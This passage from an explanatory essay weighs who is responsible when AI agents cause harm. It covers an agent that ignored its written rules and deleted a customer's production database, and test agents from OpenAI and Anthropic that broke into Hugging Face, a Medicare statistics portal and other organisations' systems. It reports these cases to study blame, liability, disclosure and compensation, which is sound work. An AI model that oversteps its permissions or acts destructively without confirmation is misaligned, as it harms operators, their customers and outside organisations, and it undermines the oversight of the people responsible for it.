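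The benefit principle protects the rental firms better, because they were third parties to the coding agent and gained at most a little from faster improvements to their software. But the principle isn't based on fault, so we can use it to decide who should pay, but not who deserves blame.

### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to charge accident costs to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the accidents it prevents.

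Imagine a host with 50,000 customers. Each year, 1 in 1,000 loses a database through an unwanted deletion. Each loss costs $20,000, for a total of $1 million a year. Delaying deletions would cost the host $100,000 a year and prevent 95% of the losses. Customers could prevent the same share if each kept a separate backup, at $200 a year per customer.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
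|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The host | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Every customer | $10,000,000 | $50,000 | $10,050,000 |

The host should therefore add the delay. If it has to pay for the losses, it will add the delay for purely financial reasons. If customers bear the losses, the host has little reason to act unless they threaten to leave, and many won't know about the danger until it is too late.

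The figures are invented, but the real delay seems to have been cheap, since Railway already had it on its website and extended it to software within days. This makes Railway a good candidate for the cheapest avoider of PocketOS's loss, though not of every loss. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had wiped data inside a database and asked for the same rescue. Someone replied that Railway keeps safeguards for deleted volumes and that this was a very different case. An operator's own copy protects against both kinds of mistake, so it may be worth $200 even though that is too much to pay for protection against deleted volumes alone.

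The party that could have avoided a loss most cheaply may also be its victim. Each rental firm could have printed Saturday's bookings on Friday night for a few cents, but it would be unfair to leave the firms with the loss for that reason, because they had no part in the decision to use the agent and no reason to expect the deletion. Calabresi allowed for such cases by treating justice as a limit on the search for lower costs.

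### Where the answers diverge

| Company | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Cheapest prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | Could make unwanted actions rarer | Knew the model, not the storage | Small from this customer, large overall | Habits that the model takes into every product |
| Cursor (tool maker) | Could pause the agent before a deletion | Had seen an agent ignore limits, according to Crane | Small from this customer, large overall | Unconfirmed actions in its own tool |
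| Railway (host) | Could delay every deletion | Knew the deletions were permanent | Small from this customer, large overall | Deleted volumes |
| PocketOS (operator) | Could restrict access and keep another copy | Knew what the data were worth | Probably the largest from this use | Mistakes inside its own data |

The principles of knowledge and cheapest prevention both assign responsibility mainly to Railway, while benefit assigns it to PocketOS and control assigns it to everyone. A company could choose whichever principle suits it, but this is harder if each principle applies only to the kind of responsibility it fits. Cheapest prevention is a good guide to who should build a safeguard, as long as it doesn't burden strangers. Blame depends on control and knowledge. Benefit matters most when someone has to pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

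On this view, Railway had the strongest duty to make the deletion reversible. It also deserves some blame, because it had a safer design and hadn't used it everywhere. PocketOS deserves some blame too, for letting its newest separate backup get three months old. That fault is milder if, as Crane says, he thought the backups at Railway would protect him.

Cursor's share of responsibility depends partly on what it promised. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. A company that advertises protection encourages customers to drop their own safeguards, so it should bear more responsibility if the protection fails. Anthropic could do least about the missing backups. But its model's tendency to act without asking was the part of the failure most likely to recur with other tools and hosts, and a fix at Railway wouldn't help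 customers of those other companies.

### Many hands

After the deletion, Cooper blamed the customer's agent, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and many people online blamed Crane. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this pattern the *problem of many hands*. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had used the phrase for government decisions involving so many officials that none of them seems answerable for the result.

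People usually blame someone for a harm if that person caused it and was at fault. Nissenbaum observed that when an organisation builds a computer system, there may be no one person who meets both conditions. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed the mechanical locks that stopped such overdoses in earlier machines, and it was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. An engineer who wrote faulty code and whoever removed the locks could each say that the other's part of the machine should have prevented the overdoses.

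In a responsibility gap nobody is at fault, whereas in the problem of many hands several people may be at fault without anyone seeming guilty enough to blame. Each person's share of the blame need not be small, because blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total the way shares of a bill do. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer because they are playing cards, neither one's guilt is halved because the other was there.

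Sharing responsibility can also make each company less careful about preventing failures. Suppose each of four companies believes that the other three will each catch 90% of an agent's dangerous mistakes. It will expect only 1 in 1,000 to get past them, and may decide that its own safeguard isn't worth the money. If all four reason this way, none of them builds a safeguard. Each company should therefore ask what would happen if the others' safeguards failed. This costs more than trusting them, but a shared plan that assigns responsibility for each safeguard can avoid pointless duplication.

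Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software owners claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability. The PocketOS agent's confession is a new version of blaming the computer. It lists rules that the agent broke, which makes it easy to forget that companies had decided to rely on written rules. Crane recognized this, arguing that instructions to a model are only advisory and that companies have to enforce limits in the systems around it.

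### Blaming the nearest person

*C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how online opinion turned against Crane. This may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control over what a technology did absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

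Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors at night over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to work out what was happening. They made serious errors, and all 228 people on board died. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots and paid less attention to the system that had prepared them so badly.

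In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the driver responsible for monitoring the car had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and that its software wasn't designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given her the monotonous task of watching a machine that nearly always worked.

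Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had compared with the blame they get. A pilot with seconds to understand a failing aircraft had little control. Crane had more, since he chose the agent and was responsible for the backups, so some of the criticism is fair. But it isn't fair to blame him entirely for the loss, because he couldn't change how Railway handled deletions. An employee watching the agent would have had a much better excuse than Crane, because nine seconds is hardly enough to read a warning and react.

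Clerks at the rental counters were in the same position as the airline employee who has to face stranded passengers, and they should bear very little responsibility. They should be polite and write down the customer's details, while the companies behind them find the data and pay for the disruption.

### How developers see their own part

Studies of people who build AI suggest that many of them think someone else in the chain is responsible. All the studies below date from before 2025, before agents like Cursor's were in wide use.

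In *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), Batya Friedman interviewed 29 computer science students about computer errors. She found that 83% thought computers make decisions or have intentions, but only 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Few of these students, then, would have thought that an AI agent's admission of fault settled who was responsible.

Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020). The practitioners accepted some responsibility but saw themselves as having technical knowledge without much power. In their view, employers, clients and legislators set the terms of a project beforehand, and users and the system itself determine much of what happens afterwards.

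For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often thought that answering the questions in ethics guidelines was outside their role or beyond their ability. Those who built general components said they couldn't know how others would use them, while those who used the components hadn't built them. Software engineers divide programs into modules so that nobody needs to understand the whole, and Widder and Nafus suggest that this habit also shapes how they think about responsibility.

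Engineers who see a problem can't always fix it. For *It's About Power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Job insecurity and companies' incentives often kept them from resolving these concerns, even though engineers are relatively powerful employees.

The samples are small and made up of volunteers, so the results can't show how common these attitudes are. They also concern individuals, and an engineer may feel powerless even in a powerful company. But the findings are a reason to give particular people the job of asking what an agent could delete, instead of relying on each engineer's conscience.

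### Product liability in the European Union

When many people contribute to a harm, the victim can get compensation without knowing who is guilty. Under *product liability*, a manufacturer must pay for harm that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer took every care. Nissenbaum recommended this kind of liability for consumer software in 1996. The EU has now adopted it in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directive makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault.

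Software now clearly counts as a product under the EU Product Liability Directive. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that this includes AI systems and software used online, but not free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. The directive's introduction says that the law should treat software developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

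A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. A developer therefore can't assume that unexpected behaviour is acceptable just because the product learns.

Component makers can also be liable. If a faulty model makes a tool defective, both the model developer and the tool maker may have to pay compensation. The model developer is not liable if the defect came from the tool's design or the tool maker's instructions. For example, if a tool maker lets a sound model change medication records without review, the defect would probably lie in the tool.

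*Joint liability* spares victims from having to work out how responsibility is divided. If an AI product injures a man, causing €30,000 in losses, and two companies are liable, he can claim the whole sum from either. The company that pays can seek a share from the other, but it bears the loss if the other is bankrupt. This can be hard on a company that contributed little, but leaving the injured man with the loss would be worse. A small software supplier can protect itself if the company using its component agrees not to seek a share from it, but no contract can remove the victim's own claim.

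The rules on updates extend a manufacturer's liability beyond the day of sale. A chair maker can usually defend himself by showing that the chair was sound when he sold it. A developer can't use this defence if it still controls the product and the defect comes from an update, or from its failure to provide an update needed for safety. If a model developer changes its model in March and an assistant that worked in February starts giving dangerous advice, the assistant's earlier record is no defence.

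The directive also keeps a defence for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Some countries may withhold the defence, so developers can't count on it everywhere.

Whether the defence excuses an AI failure depends on what the court regards as the defect. Developers can't predict individual errors, so if the defect is one strange calculation inside a model, perhaps nobody could have found it. But the court could instead decide that the defect is an agent's ability to make unlimited changes without review, which anyone could have found by looking at the settings. Courts have yet to decide such cases, but the second description seems better whenever a known safeguard would have prevented the harm.

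Victims also get help with evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* mentions wider duties to disclose documents and rules that let a court presume part of the victim's case. Without these, a patient would have to explain the inner workings of a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

### How far have the member states got?

A directive sets a result that EU countries must achieve by passing their own laws. The deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith notes that a correction changed the start date, so the rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December, rather than after 9 December as originally printed. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules.

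EU countries have been slow to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The first country adopted its law around New Year 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026). In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of the 27 countries had published draft laws. Governments often pass such laws at the last moment, so the rest may still meet the deadline, but some delays are likely.

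Victims could be hurt if their country is late in passing a law to implement the directive. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but a victim can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Two people with the same injury from the same product could therefore have different rights for a while, depending on where they live.

### Design defects in American law

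American product liability law varies by state. Under one widely used test, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Some states instead consider a design defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. The first test is easier to apply to AI agents because few consumers know what to expect from them.

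Railway's old system shows how the first test works. A lawyer could point to the 48-hour delay already on the company's website as a safer design and argue that Railway should have used it for all deletions. Railway could reply that some customers' software relied on immediate deletion, and the court would weigh that inconvenience against the risk of losing a database. The test is close to the moral question of whether a developer left out a safeguard that would have been easy to include.

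US law has long been unclear on whether software counts as a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an important early ruling on AI. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, took his own life in 2024. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where it concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

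The judge also let claims against Google continue, including one that treated it as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A company that supplies technology for someone else's product can therefore face a claim in the US too, at least if it helps integrate that technology.

The judge decided only that the case could go on, not that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other judges can follow the ruling but don't have to.

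### Would the law cover a loss like PocketOS's?

The new EU rules wouldn't have helped PocketOS even if it had been a European company whose agent reached the market after the start date. According to a European Parliament summary, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that aren't used for professional purposes. PocketOS is a company and used its data for professional purposes.

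The owner of a one-woman rental business could not claim for lost booking records either, because they are professional data, even though she is a natural person. A driver who had to pay €200 more for another car probably could not claim, because he lost money without suffering any of the listed kinds of damage. He could claim if the same agent wiped holiday photos from his own computer, but the directive's introduction says there may be no material loss if he can get them back for free, for example from a backup. Developers who provide a reliable way to undo an agent's actions can therefore reduce both the harm and their liability.

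In most US states, people can't use product liability to recover purely financial losses, such as lost business, and have to rely on their contracts instead. The US Supreme Court gave the classic justification in *East River Steamship* (1986), a dispute over defective ship turbines. The court reasoned that companies can bargain over such losses, and that without a limit a manufacturer might owe vast sums to everyone whose business suffered. PocketOS could try to argue that its data were property that the product had damaged, but courts disagree on whether data count as property in this sense.

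PocketOS would therefore probably depend on its contracts, which may cap what it can recover. The rental firms would have to rely on their contracts with PocketOS. Railway's rescue spared everyone most of the loss, but it didn't compensate them for the lost Saturday or the hours spent rebuilding records.

### Should legal and moral responsibility match?

Legal and moral responsibility don't have to be divided the same way. Courts need rules they can apply to thousands of cases, and victims need payment within a reasonable time. Measuring the exact fault of several companies would take years and could easily cost more than the damages. Joint liability allows the victim to be paid without that inquiry. A company can end up paying more than its moral share, but having to pay is not a finding of moral guilt.

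The law can also reasonably ignore some moral faults. If Railway had knowingly left the flaw unfixed and no customer had lost anything, it would still have acted wrongly, but there would be no loss to compensate. Companies sometimes owe more than the law requires. A host that can restore a customer's data in half an hour should do so even if its contract allows it to refuse.

A mismatch between who can prevent a loss and who pays for it is harmful when it removes the incentive to prevent the loss. If a host can build in a deletion delay for $2 per customer but never pays for deleted databases, the law puts the cost on the wrong party. A large customer can correct this by demanding better terms, but PocketOS had little bargaining power. Businesses are usually excluded from legal protection on the grounds that they can negotiate and insure themselves. That reasoning is convincing for a bank,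 but much less so for a small firm that didn't know about the gap in its protection.

One solution is to let very small businesses claim for lost data, perhaps up to a fixed amount so that one failure couldn't produce unlimited claims. This would raise prices a little, and some owners might become careless with their backups. The law could limit that carelessness by reducing the payment to anyone who ignored a clear warning, as the EU directive already allows when a victim's own fault contributed to the damage.

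For bodily harm, the EU rules come much closer to the moral division. If the scheduling agent in the earlier example were defective and had reached the European market after the new rules began, the patient who fell ill again after missing her infusion could claim from the developer, although she had no contract with it. The clinic couldn't claim its lost fees under the directive. That priority is right because the patient had the stronger moral claim. The directive's treatment of the physiotherapist who works alone is harder to defend. If an agent deletes her family photos and her patient records, she can claim only for the photos, though her livelihood may depend on the records.

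## What do developers owe once a system has failed?

The clinic's patient needs an infusion this week and can't wait the years a court may take to decide who pays for the failure. Before any ruling, the developer can stop the agent, tell the people it affected, help restore their appointments, compensate them, explain what happened and make a repeat less likely. Whether a developer that did nothing wrong owes them all this depends on why anyone has to repair harm.

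### Why repair harm that was nobody's fault?

In his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Onlookers are sorry that it happened, but the driver also feels what Williams called *agent-regret*, because he did it. His friends will tell him he isn't to blame, yet they would think less of him if he got over it too easily. He may also want to do something for the family, though nothing could make up for the child's death.

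Agent-regret is a feeling, and having it doesn't by itself show that the driver owes the family anything. It is also hard to apply to a company, which can't feel regret over a patient's relapse, although its engineers can. Williams offered a test for distinguishing agent-regret from the belief that one should bear the cost. Someone who accepts that he should pay, but would be just as content for an insurer to do it, has only the belief. The lorry driver would not be content with that, but most companies would. Agent-regret is a good reason to let engineers meet the people their product has harmed, but it explains little of what the company owes.

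In *What is Tort Law For?* (2011), the legal philosopher John Gardner explained the duty to repair without relying on feelings. He argued that the reasons for a duty still apply after someone fails to do it, and that the duty to repair is what remains of the original duty. If a father has promised to take his children to the beach and an emergency prevents it, he should take them the next day, or do the next best thing. Similarly, the developer had a reason to make sure its agent didn't keep the patient from her infusion. After the agent has cancelled it, the same reason supports finding her an early slot, or paying for an infusion elsewhere if there is none.

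Gardner's argument can work without fault, since the father wasn't at fault, but it does need an unmet duty. If the developer owed the patient only reasonable care, and took it, it has no unmet duty to make up for. If it owed her a result that she didn't get, it failed in its duty however hard it tried. Gardner thought that people have duties of both kinds. A duty to achieve a result is plausible when a developer promises one, for instance that its backups will restore lost files. It is much less plausible that a developer has such a duty for every answer its chatbot gives.

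The argument also weakens as the substitute becomes less like the original. An infusion on Thursday does nearly everything the one on Monday would have done, but $500 does very little of what a lost album of family photos did. The money may still be better than nothing, but the reason to pay it is then more about fairness than about the duty to protect the photos.

### Stopping the harm

The duty to stop a failing system comes from being able to stop it. A passer-by who can reach the brake of a runaway pram should pull it, no matter who let go of the handle. A developer can often stop its model faster than anyone else, so it should do so without waiting to learn who was at fault.

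Developers should also avoid destroying evidence of the failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was a research prototype, which OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated, encrypted and closed to its researchers. Deleting the prototype would have stopped it just as well, but made it harder to find out why it acted as it did.

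Stopping the system doesn't always end the danger. If an agent has found a weakness in somebody else's website, a criminal can find it too. Only the website's owner can repair it, and the owner has to know about it to do so.

### Telling the people affected: the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent had access to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

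Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. The third party in this case was Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send Services Australia security tips |
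| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the response was "not good enough", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, but had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

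A developer that passes on every suspicion will waste people's time, so waiting for the facts is sometimes reasonable. But early warnings can be worth sending even if only one suspicion in ten is a real breach. If checking a warning costs the recipient $5,000 and an early warning of a real breach prevents $100,000 of damage, each warning is worth $10,000 on average, twice its cost. The developer can send a short warning at once and the details later. OpenAI had enough information to write the incident down by 12 August, and the portal stayed online for another 34 days after that with a weakness that others could have used.

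The duty to warn doesn't depend on fault either. Someone who notices that a neighbour's lock is broken should say so, even if a stranger broke it. If she broke it herself by accident, she has a stronger reason to say so, since the neighbour may not know it's broken. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

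A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the public mailbox as well as the delay. OpenAI had a team in Australia that could have phoned the agency. The government was slow too. Its staff took five days to confirm the weakness and nine to tell the prime minister's office, and they rated the impact as low. Those nine days don't excuse the four weeks OpenAI had already taken.

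The agency and the developer may both prefer to keep a breach quiet. On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy is reasonable while a weakness can still be exploited, because an announcement could attract intruders, but that reason was much weaker once the portal was offline. The public pays for Medicare and entrusts its records to the agency, so the two organisations can't bargain away the public's claim to know.

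Developers also owe updates, because early information is often wrong. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other agencies appeared to be "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

### When the victim finds out first

Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems before it knew whose agent it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the agent had reached some internal datasets and login credentials. The company was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data, and promised to contact anyone affected as required. It advised users to replace their access keys and reported the incident to the police. On 21 July, OpenAI said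 that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain it by the time the two companies were in touch.

OpenAI then helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. Hugging Face needed this access because safety filters on commercial AI models had blocked its first attempts to analyse the attack. It had to run an open model on its own computers instead. OpenAI also said it was notifying the owners of accounts on other services that its models had used. Neither company's statement mentions a payment, and the help OpenAI offered Services Australia consisted of briefings and technical information.

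The consultancy Sibenco recounts that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The earliest breach was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. The organisations may have heard sooner. A developer can properly tell the victim first and the public later, so the timing of a public announcement is a poor measure of whether the developer met its duty to the victim.

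Hugging Face had specialists and monitoring software that caught the intrusion within days. Services Australia took almost three months to notice the one in its systems. A developer's duty to look for victims is therefore strongest when they are unlikely to find out by themselves. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on searching its records. That is about $15 million a month, or $150,000 for each of 100 organisations. Nobody could know that the harms were small without looking, though the spending seems high for harms as small as the one to Medicare.

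### Whom does the law require developers to tell?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches is currently voluntary, and that they would welcome a law requiring it (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Europe and two American states already have such laws, although not all are in force.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
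|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national market surveillance authority |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police |
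| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents involving such models | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027. A voluntary EU code for the most advanced general models sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which would probably include an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

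All three laws require a report to an authority, and none requires the developer to tell the people harmed. This is defensible because an authority can compare reports from many companies, notice that the same model is causing trouble in several places, and keep a weakness secret until someone has repaired it. But if the clinic's developer reported the failure only to a government office, the patients would still arrive on Monday for cancelled appointments.

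Other fields go further. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data must normally tell the authority within 72 hours, and must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. That duty falls mainly on the organisation that was in charge of the data, not on an outsider whose AI agent gained access to it. In England, health providers have a *duty of candour*. After an incident that causes significant harm, they must tell the patient in person as soon as they reasonably can, apologise and follow up in writing, whether or not anyone was at fault. For AI products, the developer could owe such a notice to the operator, who usually knows whom to contact. The developer would contact people directly if the operator didn't, or if there was no operator, as with Hugging Face.

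The three laws probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach even if they had applied in Australia. The agent wasn't a high-risk product under the AI Act, and the American laws are mainly about deaths, injuries and possible catastrophes. If broader definitions had covered the breach, a 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would have run out on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both before OpenAI sent its email on 10 September.

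Even those deadlines begin only when the developer learns of the incident, which took OpenAI nearly two months. A company that seldom checks its records could meet every deadline and still leave victims uninformed for a year. A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor for incidents.

Albanese announced in November that reporting would become mandatory in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the recommendation his government accepted was only to "consider" this. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a machine-edited summary of press reports, companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. That would be sensible, since the developer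 may be the only one who knows that anything happened. But the protection should cover only the reported facts, not carelessness that an investigation later uncovers. Otherwise, a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

### Restoring what people lost

Gardner's argument supports restoring what was lost before offering money for it, and van de Poel's conditions for experiments also put restoration first. If only the developer can restore what was lost, and can do so easily, it should act without waiting to settle who was at fault. As the burden of restoration grows, fault matters more, because it becomes harder to justify making a careful developer bear all of it.

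The victim often has to do most of the recovery work. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its own credentials. It would have been strange to give this work to the company whose models had just broken in. A developer in that position can provide its records of what happened and pay for specialists the victim chooses.

Restoration can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the failure. Cancelling on the 25 people who accepted the clinic's freed slots would repeat the original wrong. If an extra Saturday clinic costs $8,000, the developer could pay for it so that both groups get their appointments. The clinic would still have to decide which patients can't wait until Saturday.

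### Should compensation require proof of fault?

The clinic's patient may have lost a week's wages while her symptoms were bad, and a new appointment won't restore them. If the developer was careless, it owes her that money. Even if nobody was careless, she or someone else has to bear the loss.

An example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg suggests that people can owe compensation even for acts that were right. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. He did nothing wrong, but he should pay for the furniture. The comparison with a developer is imperfect because the hiker knew whose property he was using. Still, a company that releases an agent to millions of people also knows that its choice will harm some strangers, and it earns money from that choice. Endörfer's case for compensating the victims of useful but risky practices supports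 the view that developers can owe compensation even when releasing the system was right.

A duty to pay does little for victims who can't enforce it. Proving that an agent was badly designed could cost far more than a week's wages, and victims may not know whose agent it was. *No-fault compensation* avoids this by paying anyone who can show that the activity harmed them. New Zealand has done this for all kinds of accidental injury since 1974, and in exchange people there generally can't sue for compensation. In the United States, a fund for people injured by common vaccines gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

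A similar levy on AI agents might be small. Suppose agents carry out 10 billion tasks a year, and one in 10 million injures a third party or costs them money, with an average loss of $5,000. That makes 1,000 victims and $5 million in payments. With another $1 million for administration, the levy would be 0.06 cents per task.

The main argument against such a fund is that it weakens the incentive to be careful. If every developer pays the same levy, a company that leaves out a limit on cancellations saves money while its competitors pay for the resulting harm. The fund could charge more to developers with worse records, as motor insurers do with drivers, but a new product has no record yet. It could also pay the victim first and then recover the money from any developer that was careless. This preserves the incentive but brings back the cost of proving fault, though the fund, unlike the patient,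 can afford experts.

Victims would also still have to prove what caused their loss. The patient who missed an infusion, for example, might have relapsed anyway. The American vaccine fund presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. Nobody could write such a list for AI agents today, because their failures are too varied. It would be easier to start with a few clear cases, such as wrong payments and cancelled medical treatment.

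Another objection is that a fund for AI would treat similar victims differently. If a receptionist had cancelled the same infusion by mistake, the patient might have to prove carelessness to get anything. New Zealand avoids this unfairness by covering accidents however they happen. A country without such a scheme would need a reason to favour victims of AI. One possible reason is that a developer's records and models are much harder for an outsider to examine than a receptionist's mistake. This applies to an agent's unexplained errors, but hardly to those that its log makes obvious.

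Private insurance is also harder to provide when one failure can affect many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, worth $10 million, and the total will seldom be far from that. If all the clients use the same model and one bad update causes all their losses at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Insurers would either charge much more for this risk or exclude it. A government could cover losses above a certain amount, but then taxpayers would carry part of the risk from a commercial product.

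The case for a fund is strongest for third parties who suffer bodily harm, since they didn't choose the agent and often can't identify its developer. Even Hugging Face didn't know for five days whose models had attacked it. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau is a precedent. It uses money from the insurance industry to compensate people hit by untraced drivers. The driver must have been to blame, so it isn't a no-fault scheme. For businesses that buy agents, insurance and better contracts seem enough, except perhaps for firms as small as the physiotherapist's.

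### Explaining and apologising

Many victims would find compensation insulting if it came without any account of what happened. In *Moral Repair* (2006), the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argued that people can live together only if they trust one another to keep to shared standards and can hope that this trust is justified. Wrongdoing damages this trust and hope as well as the victim's body or property. *Moral repair* means restoring the trust and hope, which requires those responsible to acknowledge the wrong, make amends where they can, and reaffirm the standard they broke. Walker thought the wider community also has a part in this, because victims are hurt again when nobody believes them.

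Her account suits companies better than Williams's does. To rely on a developer, a patient needs reason to believe that it will behave differently, whether or not it feels anything. A company can give her that reason by changing its product and letting outsiders check the change. An apology alone can't, since it takes a company little effort and lawyers may have written it.

Walker was concerned with wrongs, so her account offers less guidance on harm that was nobody's fault. A careful developer has no wrong to confess, but it still owes the people affected an explanation, because they need to know whether they remain in danger and whether they should have done something differently. Anyone who holds the relevant records can owe this explanation, even if they were not at fault. Although Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, it apologised to its users for the disruption because they had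 trusted it with their data.

OpenAI's first explanation of the Medicare breach was that its "models took actions we did not intend". This was presumably true, but it left out the company's own decisions. Its account of the Hugging Face breach became more useful over time. At first, as The Record noted, OpenAI did not say what data its models had accessed or how long they had been inside. It asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, and it published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in the report that it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A victim can learn from such an admission whether the cause was bad luck or carelessness. Cruise, by contrast, left the most important fact out of its written reports to the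 regulator.

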